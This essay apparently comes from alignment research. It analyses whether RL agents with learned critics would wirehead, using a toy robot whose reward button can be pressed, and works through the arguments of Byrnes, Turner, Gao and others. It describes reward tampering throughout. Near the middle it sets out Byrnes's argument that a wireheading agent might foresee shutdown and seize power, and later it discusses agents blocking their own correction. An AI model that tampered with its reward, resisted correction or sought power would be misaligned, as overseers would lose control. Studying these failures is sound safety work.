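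The protection is harder to keep in a practical approximation. In the forum post's example, an AI flags every handwritten 9 in a set of images. A neural network scores the AI's decisions and is trained on human corrections after each step. If the AI does whatever the network scores highest now, it doesn't wirehead unless the network scores wireheading highest, but it also does no planning. If it plans by predicting what a future version of the network will score highly, it could benefit from influencing the people who supply the corrections. One test the post suggests is whether the AI would press a magic button that rewrote those people's brains. One remedy is to have the AI predict future corrections with a model that leaves out the AI's influence on those corrections.

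Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning applies the same approach to reward. The agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. They prove that this alone is not enough to make the agent differ from one that maximises reward. If the agent believes that a reward of r in state s shows that the true utility of s is r, its expected utility equals its expected reward.

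Suppose the robot has a single step in which it can either put away a piece of trash or press the button. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, trash matters and a press is worth 0. Under the second, the number in memory matters and a press is worth 10. Cleaning is worth 1 under both, so a history of cleaning can't distinguish between them. The robot knows that a press will produce a reward of 10, and that it would take this reward as proof that the number in memory matters. It therefore scores the press at 10 before pressing, and chooses it over cleaning.

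To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare the reward the agent predicts it will observe with the reward it should expect given its beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if these two forecasts agree in every state the action might lead to. Pressing the button is forbidden because the first forecast gives a reward of 10 with certainty and the second gives it a probability of 50%. Cleaning is allowed because both forecasts give a reward of 1 with certainty.

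Under this constraint, the agent's score provably reduces to expected utility under its present beliefs about the utility function, so reward drops out of the formula. The constraint doesn't require a list of actions that count as tampering. The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the reward signal is intact and that at least one permitted action exists. Building beliefs about utility that reliably meet the first condition remains an open problem.

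Without the constraint, the robot would still choose the press in this example even if it scored by its present beliefs, because the press would score 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and cleaning would score 1. It would reject the press only if it gave the memory hypothesis a probability below 10%.

### Where a learned critic fits

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, draws on Dewey's paper to contrast two kinds of agent. A reward learner treats the source of its reward as part of the outside world and learns to predict how much reward it will give. An observation-utility agent contains its utility function and uses it to score each imagined future. Tampering with the function later can't improve a plan's score, because the agent scores the plan with the function it has now. This design avoids what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading.

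In the comments under Byrnes's post on the threat from brain-like AGI, Demski and Byrnes disagreed about how to classify a planner with a learned value function. Byrnes had written that the value function might differ from the reward function. Demski replied that it is supposed to. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A value function is correct when it solves the equation that relates it to the reward function and the world model. Demski added that an agent imagining whole futures could add up the rewards if it had access to the reward function. Byrnes answered that it doesn't have access, since reward may depend on things that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased. Demski said that learning the reward function was "asking for trouble", but he said the same of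 hard-coding it.

Byrnes defended the design by instead treating the value function as a messy utility function and the reward function as an outside process that occasionally edits it. On this view, the agent has no automatic incentive to wirehead, although it could acquire one, just as some people are hedonists and others aren't. Demski found this reasonable but called the arrangement a mess, because it is hard to see what feedback would rule out the interpretation in which wireheading is good. The two hypotheses about trash and memory are a small example of this difficulty.

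Byrnes is right that the critic acts as a utility function within a single decision, where its score determines the choice even if the reward would be quite different. But the comparison leaves out that a critic's score can be wrong, which Demski's definition captures. The score predicts reward, and TD learning revises it whenever the reward received differs from the prediction. A current-utility agent that gives the button plan 0 has made no mistake about reward, because its score doesn't predict reward.

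This difference appears once both robots have correct information. If a current-utility robot learns what the button does to its reward memory, its score for the button stays at 0. The robot with a learned critic also starts at 0 if its reward model predicts 0 for a press and its critic predicts 0 for everything afterward. Correcting the prediction for one press raises its score to 8.1, and then correcting the critic's estimate of what follows raises it to 81.

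Like a model-based utility function, the critic in MuZero takes an inferred internal state as its input, which is the right kind of input for avoiding false observations. But training on received reward determines which features of that state the critic responds to, and no designer has specified that trash should be one of them.

Everitt and Hutter briefly consider an agent that more closely resembles a planner with a learned critic. At each step, it would act on its current beliefs about the utility function, which it would revise using the rewards received so far. They observe that such an agent would optimise a different utility function at every step. The planner behaves in much the same way, but it has no separate beliefs about utility to compare with its reward predictions, so it can't apply their test for forbidden actions.

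Some of the guarantees still hold when a critic replaces the utility function. A planner that scores every future with its present critic doesn't have the hedonistic agent's reason to modify itself, because making its future critic more lenient wouldn't raise a plan's score now. If the planner also doesn't predict how its critic will change, it gains nothing by protecting the critic. Both points would hold whatever the critic values, even if its weights were random.

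The guarantee for realistic agents also requires that the planner can predict its own behaviour after an update, and that the function it is protecting stays fixed unless the planner itself chooses to change it. Everitt and colleagues say that they consider only changes that the agent makes to its own utility function. In Byrnes's picture, a learning rule separate from the planner edits the critic after every reward, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

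The robot will reject the button only if the function it uses to evaluate plans gives the button a low value even when the robot's predictions are accurate. In the older papers, the designers supply this function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the initial utility function captures what people want, and Hibbard assumes that the designers' description matches something in the learned model. The argument from current values relies only on premise 3, that the critic scores tampering below the task. Whether this is true depends on how the critic generalises from its training.

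Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into theorems about ideal agents, because practical agents are rarely perfect reasoners. They add that intelligent agents have an incentive to come closer to the ideal, so the theorems may describe them better as they improve. This is reassuring for a current-utility agent with a well-chosen utility function. But as the robot's learned critic gets better at predicting reward, its score for the button plan rises from 0 towards 81.

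## What the critic learns once tampering has been rewarded

The score rises because the critic keeps learning, and a TD update doesn't record where the reward came from. A reward of 10 that the robot wrote into its own reward memory changes the estimate just as a reward of 10 for cleaning would. If the agent tampers, even by accident, the critic's estimate of tampering's value rises, and with enough repetition it approaches the actual return from tampering. This convergence is the first serious objection to the argument from current values.

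The objection applies only when premise 2 fails, meaning the agent has already received some reward for tampering. How serious the objection is therefore depends on how many rewarded presses it takes to change the robot's choice and how likely those presses are.

### Eleven presses

Suppose the critic gives 0 for standing beside the button, and the robot bumps into the button while chasing trash. A press brings a reward of 10 and leaves the robot where it was. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

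V ← V + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9V − V) = 0.99V + 1

The estimate is 1 after one press and 1.99 after two. After k presses it is

V = 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

After ten presses, the value is 9.56. The eleventh raises it to 10.47, above the critic's value of 10 for standing by the trash. So after a single accidental press, the critic's values alone still strongly favor cleaning.

From the trash, the threshold is a little higher because the walk to the button takes two steps. Cleaning scores 10 throughout the table. A plan that ends at the button and is scored there with the critic's estimate gets 0.81V, which passes 10 only after 14 presses. A reward model can greatly reduce the number of presses needed. If it learns from one press that pressing brings 10, a plan to walk over and press once scores 8.1 + 0.729V, which passes 10 after three presses.

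| Presses so far | Critic's estimate beside the button | Walk to the button, critic only | Walk and press once, with a corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| 14 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 17.7 |
| 69 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 44.6 |
| No limit | 100 | 81 | 81 |

With a horizon of four steps, the robot's plan can include two presses. Their predicted rewards add 8.1 + 7.29 = 15.39 to the plan's score, so one real press is enough even if the critic has learned almost nothing. The critic's slow learning protects the robot only if the reward model also learns slowly, or if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to use it.

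The counts are calculated as if only presses changed the estimate, but walking away also moves it towards 8.1, the value of going back to the trash.

Once the button plan scores higher than cleaning, the planner chooses to press, and every press raises the score again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point about reward hacking in general: an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". Premise 4 no longer helps, because the robot still judges every plan by its present critic, which now gives pressing the higher score. Even an agent that considered each change to its values before accepting it, the idea behind *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), would accept learning from another press if its critic already scored pressing higher.

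The critic may learn to value one way of tampering and not another. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. He says it will probably want the button pressed, but won't necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire behind it. If it shorted the wire once, its value function would update, and it would want to do that and similar things again. The agent must therefore experience each route to the reward before the critic learns to value it, unless the network generalises from one route to another.

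### What the convergence theorems require

The theorems that Turner dismisses concern algorithms like Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, states the conditions under which these estimates approach the true values of the best possible policy with probability 1. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each pair must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

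For the robot, the limit would be 81 for setting off towards the button and 1 + 0.9 × 81 = 73.9 for putting away one more piece of trash first. Its fixed step size of 0.1 breaks the last condition, but this does no harm here, because shrinking steps average out random variation and the robot's rewards have none. The requirement to keep trying everything matters most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which credits the original algorithm to Watkins and its formal treatment to Watkins and Dayan, describes a version in which the agent's random exploration fades to nothing, but the agent must still visit every state and action infinitely often.

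Trying an action infinitely many times may not be enough for its estimated value to converge to the true one. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), which sets out to prove convergence in a form that a computer can check, points out a requirement that is easy to overlook. If the step size depends on the total time elapsed, the step sizes used on visits to each state and action must add up to infinity. Suppose the robot used a step size of 1/t at time t and pressed the button only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever. Those step sizes add up to 1. Starting from 0, its estimate for the button would level off at about 9.7, just short of cleaning's 10.

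These results also assume that the critic is a table with a separate entry for each case or, in some extensions, a linear function. They don't cover deep networks like MuZero's, whose estimate for one situation changes when they train on another.

A critic can also converge without favouring the button. If the robot always walks back to the trash, the correct value beside the button is 8.1. A critic that has learned this has converged on the value of cleaning and makes no errors on anything the robot does. It would output 100 only if it were also right about a policy of pressing, which requires either experience of pressing or some way to generalise to it.

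Turner's answer to the theorems was that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) reach a similar formal result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that are guaranteed to end up performing as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep testing possibilities, since it can never be sure that it hasn't missed a better one. They prove that for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either cause it or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. Much of the field avoids this result by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake.

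The theorem supports Turner's claim that nobody should want an agent that explores enough to meet the strongest guarantees. But "any event" includes pressing the reward button. An agent that did explore that much would tamper too, unless something put tampering permanently out of reach first. (The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. A button that never wears out might break that assumption, but Cohen and colleagues say that the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without it.)

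One proposed agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who sometimes takes over its actions. The chance that the agent hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn. That chance falls towards zero over time, and the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. If the mentor never presses the button, exploration won't lead to the first rewarded press, but the agent could still press it if its world model predicted the reward.

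### How likely the agent is to find the button

In a reply to Turner's essay, Leo Gao agrees that a trained agent need not care about reward, but he disputes Turner's conclusion about wireheading. Gao distinguishes the policy, which acts, from the learning algorithm, which searches for policies that would have received high reward. When the agent's own computer is part of the world it acts in, some possible policies overwrite the stored reward or deceive the sensors, and these get the most reward. Such a policy doesn't need a concept of reward. It might aim for a large number in a particular memory register, which is a fact about the outside world, just as a full trash can is. Gao therefore expects sufficiently powerful learning algorithms to tend to select policies that wirehead.

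He says that whether a particular algorithm does so depends on how powerful it is, how easy it is for a policy to tamper, and the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning which rules it tends to learn when several fit the data equally well.

A commenter objected to the first of these, arguing that credit assignment, however powerful the algorithm, can only use feedback on what the agent did, much as the gradient of a program with branches reflects only the branch that ran. An algorithm therefore can't reinforce tampering if the policy never tampers. The reply was that a learning algorithm doesn't have to watch the current policy and adjust it slightly. At the extreme, it could be a huge network with its own world model, choosing which policies to try in order to learn as much as it can. It would find the button because it would be looking for unexplored possibilities.

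I think both are right about different systems, and the commenter's description fits the robot better.

TD learning changes the estimate for a press only after a press or something the network treats as similar. A stronger algorithm might predict the reward without first pressing by accident. Everitt and colleagues argue that people can readily see how such exploits would bring reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learner designed to maximise reward could not work it out too.

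The chance that a robot tampers by accident depends heavily on how many random actions tampering takes. Suppose the robot has five possible actions and picks one at random on one step in a hundred, so each particular wrong action has a 1 in 500 chance on any step. If its planner turns it back towards the trash whenever it strays, reaching the button and pressing it takes three particular random choices in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 125 million. If the button were within reach of the trash, the chance would be 1 in 500. But a thousand robots that acted ten times a second and trained one shared critic would make even the rarer sequence about once every three and a half hours.

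In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train an agent to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agent also received reward for relieving three artificial needs, and in some runs it had an easy tampering action that reset all three at once. Without this action, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task. With it, only 2 of 80 did. In one of the settings, Metoyer then penalized the agent for each use of the action. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs solved the task, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

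This experiment is not a clean example of a critic converging on tampering. Relieving needs could bring at most 0.75 per episode, whereas routes that reached the goal with a reset or two along the way returned at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. An accurate critic would have favoured the goal. The agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset less often than chance. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is safer than saying it learned to tamper. PPO also doesn't use its critic to choose among plans. The experiment does support Gao's point that ease matters, and it suggests that an easy tampering action can ruin training even when the best policy would use it only on the way to the goal.

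An agent might also avoid the button deliberately, as Turner expects a capable one to do. Byrnes gives the example of never smoking so as not to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and notes that the agent must understand itself and its situation and be able to act with foresight. The robot with MuZero's design can't do this, because it has no model of how a press would change its critic. An agent also needs this foresight before any presses make the button attractive.

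### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes accepts that the updates push towards wireheading. In the ninth post of his series on brain-like AGI, he asks how far reward should change the critic. If the critic came to judge every plan exactly as the reward function does, the agent would wirehead. But the critic starts out random and useless. The designers chose the reward function to give the agent its goals, so a critic that has hardly moved towards it has learned none. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22, because the designers need the critic to converge on the reward function partly but not completely.

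The first half of the dilemma is true only if "exactly" covers plans the agent has never carried out. A critic that makes no errors while the robot cleans may still have learned nothing about the button, as the estimate of 8.1 showed. The designers can't tell from the robot's ordinary work whether the critic is also accurate about untried plans.

Byrnes thinks wireheading would be a harmful failure. Before it starts, an agent that wants to wirehead can foresee that people will shut it down and repair the fault. It then has a reason to secure its surroundings first, and for a very capable agent this could mean seizing power on a large scale. People tend to picture someone on a drug, too blissful to plan anything, but that picture could apply only after wireheading has started.

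Byrnes returns to the dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He again separates the algorithm that learns how the world works from the one that updates the agent's desires. Over time the second algorithm fits those desires more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes and loopholes. He calls too loose a fit under-sculpting and too close a fit over-sculpting, and he treats wireheading as a special case of over-sculpting.

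The agent must keep learning about the world to remain useful, but designers might stop or limit the updates to its desires. Byrnes expects advanced agents to keep learning after they leave the laboratory, in surroundings no programmer controls. If he is right, keeping the robot away from the button during training only postpones the problem, which makes limiting later updates to its desires more attractive.

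### Stopping or limiting the updates

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which sets the critic's learning rate to zero after a fixed time. If the designers did this while the robot had only ever cleaned, no number of presses would raise the critic's estimate. They would have to freeze the reward model as well, because even if the critic's estimate beside the button stayed at 0, a reward model that had learned from one press would still give two imagined presses a score of 15.39. Byrnes's division between beliefs and desires doesn't settle where a reward model belongs, since the model both predicts something about the world and contributes directly to the score.

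Byrnes thinks early stopping is too crude. In ordinary machine learning, it works when a network learns the true, simple pattern before it fits the noise. He doubts that the desires people want an agent to have are always simpler than the ones they don't. An agent that receives negative reward when someone catches it misleading them could learn to dislike being misleading or to dislike getting caught. He expects it to learn to dislike getting caught first, because that is more directly connected to the other person's visible reaction. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. The robot's critic could likewise have learned from the start to value numbers in the reward memory, and freezing it before the first press would not remove that desire.

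Another remedy is for designers to put a desire in by hand. They would find a concept such as human flourishing inside the trained network, edit the critic to value it very highly, and then stop the updates. Byrnes says it would be more realistic to let updates continue but prevent this desire from fading and any other from becoming comparably strong. He proposed a plan of this kind in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it.

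The agent could also limit its own updates, either by avoiding certain experiences or by interfering directly with its learning process. Byrnes thinks that agents with goals for the distant future will usually want to do this, because changing their goals would make the present ones harder to achieve. He doesn't think this is inevitable, and points out that people often welcome the ways their desires change with age. Whether the behaviour is good for the designers depends on the desires it protects. It could keep a cleaning robot honest, or prevent anyone from correcting a robot that had learned to value the wrong thing.

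Byrnes's last remedy, modelled on human compassion, is to update the critic only in selected situations. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings from faces, voices and touch when those people are physically present. When nobody is there, the learning would stop, but what the brain had learned would still respond to the thought of someone suffering, so people wouldn't steadily unlearn their concern for absent friends. A similar rule for the robot might update the critic only while a trusted sensor confirms that trash is going into the can. The designers would then need a sensor that the robot couldn't deceive, which is one of the problems they started with.

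All these remedies risk under-sculpting, and Byrnes describes two problems with it. The smaller is path dependence. When an agent maximises its reward function, people can at least read that function and think about what would score highly under it. If the updates stop partway, what the agent ends up wanting depends on which desires it happened to acquire first. Those depend on its training environment and perhaps even on its random initialisation.

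The greater drawback of freezing an agent's desires concerns what Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. Ideas like flourishing and helpfulness are loose bundles of associations that shift as an agent learns more. A new situation may fit some of the associations well and others badly. A person can then think the case over and consult their innate reactions, which keep supplying fresh feedback. An agent with frozen desires has no such feedback to consult. Even the robot would face a small version of this problem the first time it found a broken lamp or a letter dropped on the floor.

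Byrnes offers no solution to the dilemma. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still describes writing code that would give such an agent good social motives as an unsolved problem. A commenter on the 2025 post adds that the two terms wrongly suggest a safe point between them, when an agent can have both problems at once. The robot could easily be in that state after a few dozen presses, with a critic that already prefers the button and has never learned what to do about the letter.

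## Whether a critic can favour tampering before the agent has tried it

The robot may favour tampering without any of those presses. Its experience of cleaning fits a rule about trash and a rule about the number in the reward memory equally well. If its networks have learned the rule about the memory, a plan to press the button can score well the first time the robot considers it. Premise 2 would still be true, since the robot has never received reward for tampering, but premise 3 would be false.

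The critic can favour tampering before the robot has tried it only if the robot's world model predicts that a press will write 10 into the memory and its reward model or critic attaches value to that number. A capable robot could easily make the prediction. Whether training would attach value to the number is less clear, because that depends on credit assignment.

### Which features receive the credit

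In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes discusses how timing, built-in biases, and the order in which an agent learns things influence whether it comes to want reward itself.

A reward mostly strengthens whatever the agent was representing just before the reward arrived. The agent sees trash fall into the can slightly before the reward, whereas the reward signal arrives with the reward, so the representation of the trash falling is more likely to be strengthened than that of the signal.

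In a thought experiment by Byrnes, someone behind a one-way mirror secretly uses an implant to stimulate your brain's reward system whenever you look at wispy clouds. You would come to like looking at them, and you probably wouldn't stop when you learned about the implant. In a second thought experiment, a machine hands you a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You would want the cookies, and if you could break into the machine and take them, you would forget about the clouds. The cookie gets most of the credit because it is easy to notice and comes just before the reward. The robot's reward memory is like the implant if the robot can't see it, but more like the cookie if a display shows the robot its score a moment before each update.

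An agent's design can also bias credit towards some features. Byrnes suggests that brains may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract knowledge. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes illness, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. This may be because the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds. Designers could try something similar by keeping the reward signal out of the world model's inputs. A commenter who proposed this to Byrnes admitted that it would fail if the agent learned to inspect its own running code.

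The order of learning matters because of what psychologists call blocking. Once one cue predicts a reward accurately, an animal learns little about another cue that predicts the same reward. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A person learns as a child that eating candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. This doesn't make them want those signals, because the candy already predicts the reward and leaves no error for the learning rule to correct.

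### Blocking in the robot

A very simple reward model shows how much depends on this order. Suppose it predicts

predicted reward = w₁T + w₂M

where T is 1 if a piece of trash goes into the can and 0 otherwise, and M is the number that the world model expects to find in the reward memory. Both weights start at 0. After each step, the learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error and to the size of its feature:

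w₁ ← w₁ + α(r − predicted reward)T

w₂ ← w₂ + α(r − predicted reward)M

Every piece of trash gives T = 1, M = 1 and a reward of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data. A press gives T = 0 and M = 10, so its predicted reward is 10 times the weight on the memory.

| What the robot learned | Credit to trash | Credit to the memory | Predicted reward for a press |
|---|---|---|---|
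| Trash first, the memory later | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Both together, with the trash feature twice as strong | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| Both together, equally strong | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| The memory first, trash later | 0% | 100% | 10 |

All four robots perfectly predict the reward for cleaning, and none has ever pressed the button. A robot that starts with a camera and learns about its own hardware much later would probably resemble the one in the top row, but it might not if it began training with detailed knowledge of computers.

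Blocking also depends on how accurate the first predictor is. Suppose the robot's trash sensor misses one piece in ten, leaving the memory at 0 even though the trash went into the can. The memory still predicts reward exactly, but trash no longer does. If the robot can tell in advance which pieces the sensor will miss, credit gradually moves from the trash to the memory. With a step size of 0.1, a robot that began with all its credit on trash would on average have moved half of it to the memory after about 150 pieces, and 91% after 500. Its predicted reward for a press would by then have risen from 0 to 9.1, although it had only ever cleaned.

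Byrnes has made a similar argument against his own optimism. People who rate an AI's work make mistakes, so its training will include many cases in which helpful work is not rewarded or unhelpful work is. The AI could then form a concept of what leads to reward that predicts reward better than helpfulness does. He answers that such a concept gets much of the credit only if the agent can recognise it before the reward arrives.

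The robot example supports both sides of this exchange. If the robot can't tell which pieces the sensor will miss, its world model predicts 0.9 in the memory for every piece. The memory then predicts reward no better than the trash does, so the weight on the memory stays close to zero. Even a robot that can tell might credit something else. If the sensor misses only black trash, "trash that isn't black" predicts reward as well as the memory does, and a robot that learned this rule would have no reason to press the button.

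### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes expects an agent to have a weak wireheading drive by default, wanting more reward when other things are equal, but not a strong drive, which would make it care about nothing else. An agent that knows about its own reward will sometimes be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrives, and the learning rule will then give that thought some credit. To prevent this entirely, designers would probably have to find the concept of reward inside the trained network and hold its value at neutral. But the learning rule also credits food, friendship and whatever else the agent was thinking about, so Byrnes thinks an agent avoids the strong drive automatically as long as something other than reward has received credit at least once.

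Turner's position is closer to this than the title of his essay suggests. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he claims that agents will not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", so an agent with a weak drive wouldn't contradict him.

A single past credit doesn't seem enough to rule out the strong drive, because later updates can remove it. The robot with the faulty sensor started with all its credit on trash, but after 500 pieces less than a tenth of that credit remained.

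A weak drive may also be enough to cause tampering. Suppose a share s of the robot's credit is on the memory, and cleaning is still worth 10. If the robot plans far ahead, a lifetime of pressing scores 81 × s, so it goes to the button when s is above about 12%. If each press wrote 100 instead of 10, a little over 1% would be enough. Byrnes points out that people like to feel good, but nobody infers that they would throw someone down an elevator shaft for a slightly comfier chair. This example is reassuring about slight gains in comfort, but tampering can offer very large gains in reward.

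These thresholds assume that the predicted reward keeps rising in proportion to the number in memory. The robot has only seen a 0 or a 1 there, and its network might treat a 10 as a 1. Each press would then have a predicted reward of at most 1, and a lifetime of pressing would score at most 8.1. The robot would keep cleaning even with a strong drive, because it would lose two steps of reward by walking to the button.

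### When the reward model and the critic disagree

The reward model and the critic are separate networks in a planner like MuZero, so they may generalise differently. Suppose the reward model attributes reward entirely to the memory and correctly predicts 10 for a press, while the critic still gives 0 for standing beside the button. A plan to walk to the button and press it once then scores 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is less than the 10 for cleaning, so a robot that plans three steps ahead keeps cleaning up the trash. With a fourth step, the plan includes a second press and scores 15.39, so the robot goes to the button, even though its values and the critic's error are unchanged. A plan of n steps includes n − 2 presses and scores 81 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻²).

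| Steps in the plan | Presses | Score for the button plan | Weight on the critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8.1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 2 | 15.4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 8 | 46.1 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 20 | 71.2 | 0.10 |

As the search gets longer, a plan's score depends more on predicted reward and less on the critic, so a critic that has learned nothing about the button offers less protection. This can happen even if the reward model is only partly correct. If it splits credit evenly and predicts 5 for a press, the button plan's score rises from 7.7 with four steps to 11 with five.

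The opposite disagreement can make the robot keep postponing its walk to the button. Suppose the critic gives 100 for standing beside the button, but the reward model predicts 0 for a press. A robot that plans two steps ahead walks straight to the button, because 0.81 × 100 = 81. If it plans three steps ahead, walking there and pressing once scores 72.9, but putting away one more piece of trash and then walking there scores 73.9. So the robot cleans for one step, plans again with the same result, and never sets off for the button.

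The agent could also remove the disagreement by learning from imagined experience. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes notes that an agent can run through a hypothetical sequence, find a place where its critic and its reward model are inconsistent, and update one to match the other. If the robot updated its critic, 14 imagined presses would raise the critic's estimate as far as 14 real ones, which is enough to make the walk worthwhile even without counting the reward model's prediction. The critic would then favour tampering before the robot had touched the button. If the robot updated the reward model instead, the predicted reward for a press would fall.

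All this assumes that the reward model predicts the reward on a single step. Reward models that learn from human judgements may not do this, because people tend to approve of a state when they expect good things to follow from it. The model can then assign a high immediate reward to a state that only leads to reward later. A planner that adds its critic's estimate of future reward would count that later reward twice.

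### Gwern's bandit

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that Turner's claim fails even for methods such as PPO, to which Turner limited it, because these methods can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward. His example, in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is a two-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two levers and receives a reward of 1 or 0 each time.

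Suppose a simple network with no input learns that the left lever gives a reward. The experimenter then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever. The network keeps choosing left. If training resumes, it slowly learns to choose right instead, and it will probably be just as slow to adjust the next time the reward moves.

Gwern then replaces it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and feeds it the rewards it has received so far. The training method is the same. When the levers swap after training, this network chooses the wrong one a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switches to the other. Its weights are frozen, so the adjustment comes entirely from how it processes its recent rewards.

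Gwern takes this to mean that the network has learned something equivalent to Bayesian reasoning about whether the levers have swapped. To see where a figure like five could come from, suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A payment of 0 is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the chance of a recent swap starts at 1 in 500, four zeros in a row raise it to about 34% and a fifth to about 67%, so the network should change levers after the fifth.

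He also describes a version in which the network receives an extra input showing which lever currently gives reward. The network would learn to use this input and could then switch levers without first getting a disappointing result. This version is the one relevant to untried tampering, because the network acts on information about a reward it has not yet received from the new lever.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks people make too much of results like these. In a comment under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he calls them "extremely basic RL theory". Any good policy for the game must depend on what has happened so far, because the agent doesn't know at the start which lever gives reward. Gwern accepts that the phenomenon is unsurprising, but one example of a network that follows reward, although the algorithm that trained it had no model of the world,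 is enough for his argument.

The example establishes that, but it doesn't show that the network plans. Gwern points out that once the network has solved the game, a one-line rule could replace it: keep the same lever if the recent rewards add up to more than 5, and otherwise switch. Such a rule follows reward without predicting anything.

The robot would learn to follow reward in this way only if doing so helped it earn reward in training. Suppose the designers train it in many buildings, rewarding it for trash in some and for bottles or laundry in others, and give it its past rewards as input. The best policy is then to notice what has just brought reward and do more of it. After a single accidental press, the robot might return to the button at once, with no change to its weights. If each building also had a note on the wall explaining what earned reward there, the robot could learn to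 rely on the notes, and it might go to the button before its first press if a note described it. A robot that earned reward for trash in every building would gain nothing from tracking its rewards and might never learn to do so.

It is also uncertain how far such learning generalises. Researchers who trained recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps found that the networks kept adapting surprisingly well for up to 1,000 steps, but they couldn't explain the mechanism. The longer episodes were also more of the same game. To press the button, the robot would have to extend its habit of following reward to a source unlike any in its training. The bandit doesn't test this, because both of its levers are legitimate sources of reward.

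### Whether more capable planners predict reward better

In an answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd, who has studied the role of dopamine in human decisions, argues that agents will generally aim at reward if they choose the actions with the highest estimated total future reward and are intelligent enough to estimate it accurately. He thinks people do this too, but badly, and that the more rational and capable someone is, the more strictly they will pursue future reward.

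A commenter replies that any such tendency must be weak, because many very rational people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they value most. The commenter adds that even if intelligent people preferred classical music to K-pop, this wouldn't make classical music the true target of musical taste.

Herd's conclusion follows almost by definition for an agent whose estimates are accurate about everything, including tampering. But greater capability might improve the agent's world model without improving its estimates of reward. If the robot assigns no credit to the memory, its predicted reward for pressing the button is 10 × 0 = 0, however well it understands the button. Byrnes notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a new fact can still change a decision. If the robot assigns even 20% of its credit to the memory, learning what the button does is enough to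 make it go to the button, provided it plans far enough ahead.

A better reason to worry about capability is that a more capable robot is more likely to work out which pieces of trash the faulty sensor will miss. Blocking survived the faulty sensor only when the robot couldn't tell this. Once it can, credit can start moving from the trash to the memory. A better world model would therefore both help the robot foresee what a press does and give it more reason to want the result.

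One commenter notes that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, scored positions partly with a learned value function and partly by playing many random games to the end and averaging the results, so its search partly used actual reward. Replying to a similar claim about AlphaZero, Turner says that a learned evaluator may have picked up something that only accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Gwern counters that AlphaZero's search can reach the end of the game, where the rules settle who has won. Unlike either program's search, the robot's never reaches an actual reward, so Turner's doubt about the evaluator also applies to the robot's reward model.

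Another commenter has questioned whether an agent would stop at wanting its reward button pressed. In this commenter's view, a very simple agent would enjoy watching videos of someone pressing the button, a slightly smarter one would want a person to press the real button, and one a little smarter still would realise that a wire connects the button to its reward circuit and turn its attention to the wire. Byrnes replies that the videos bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in them. He also thinks an agent that knew all about wires could still leave this one alone, because shorting it would destroy what the agent regards as the best thing in the world and stop it caring about the loss.

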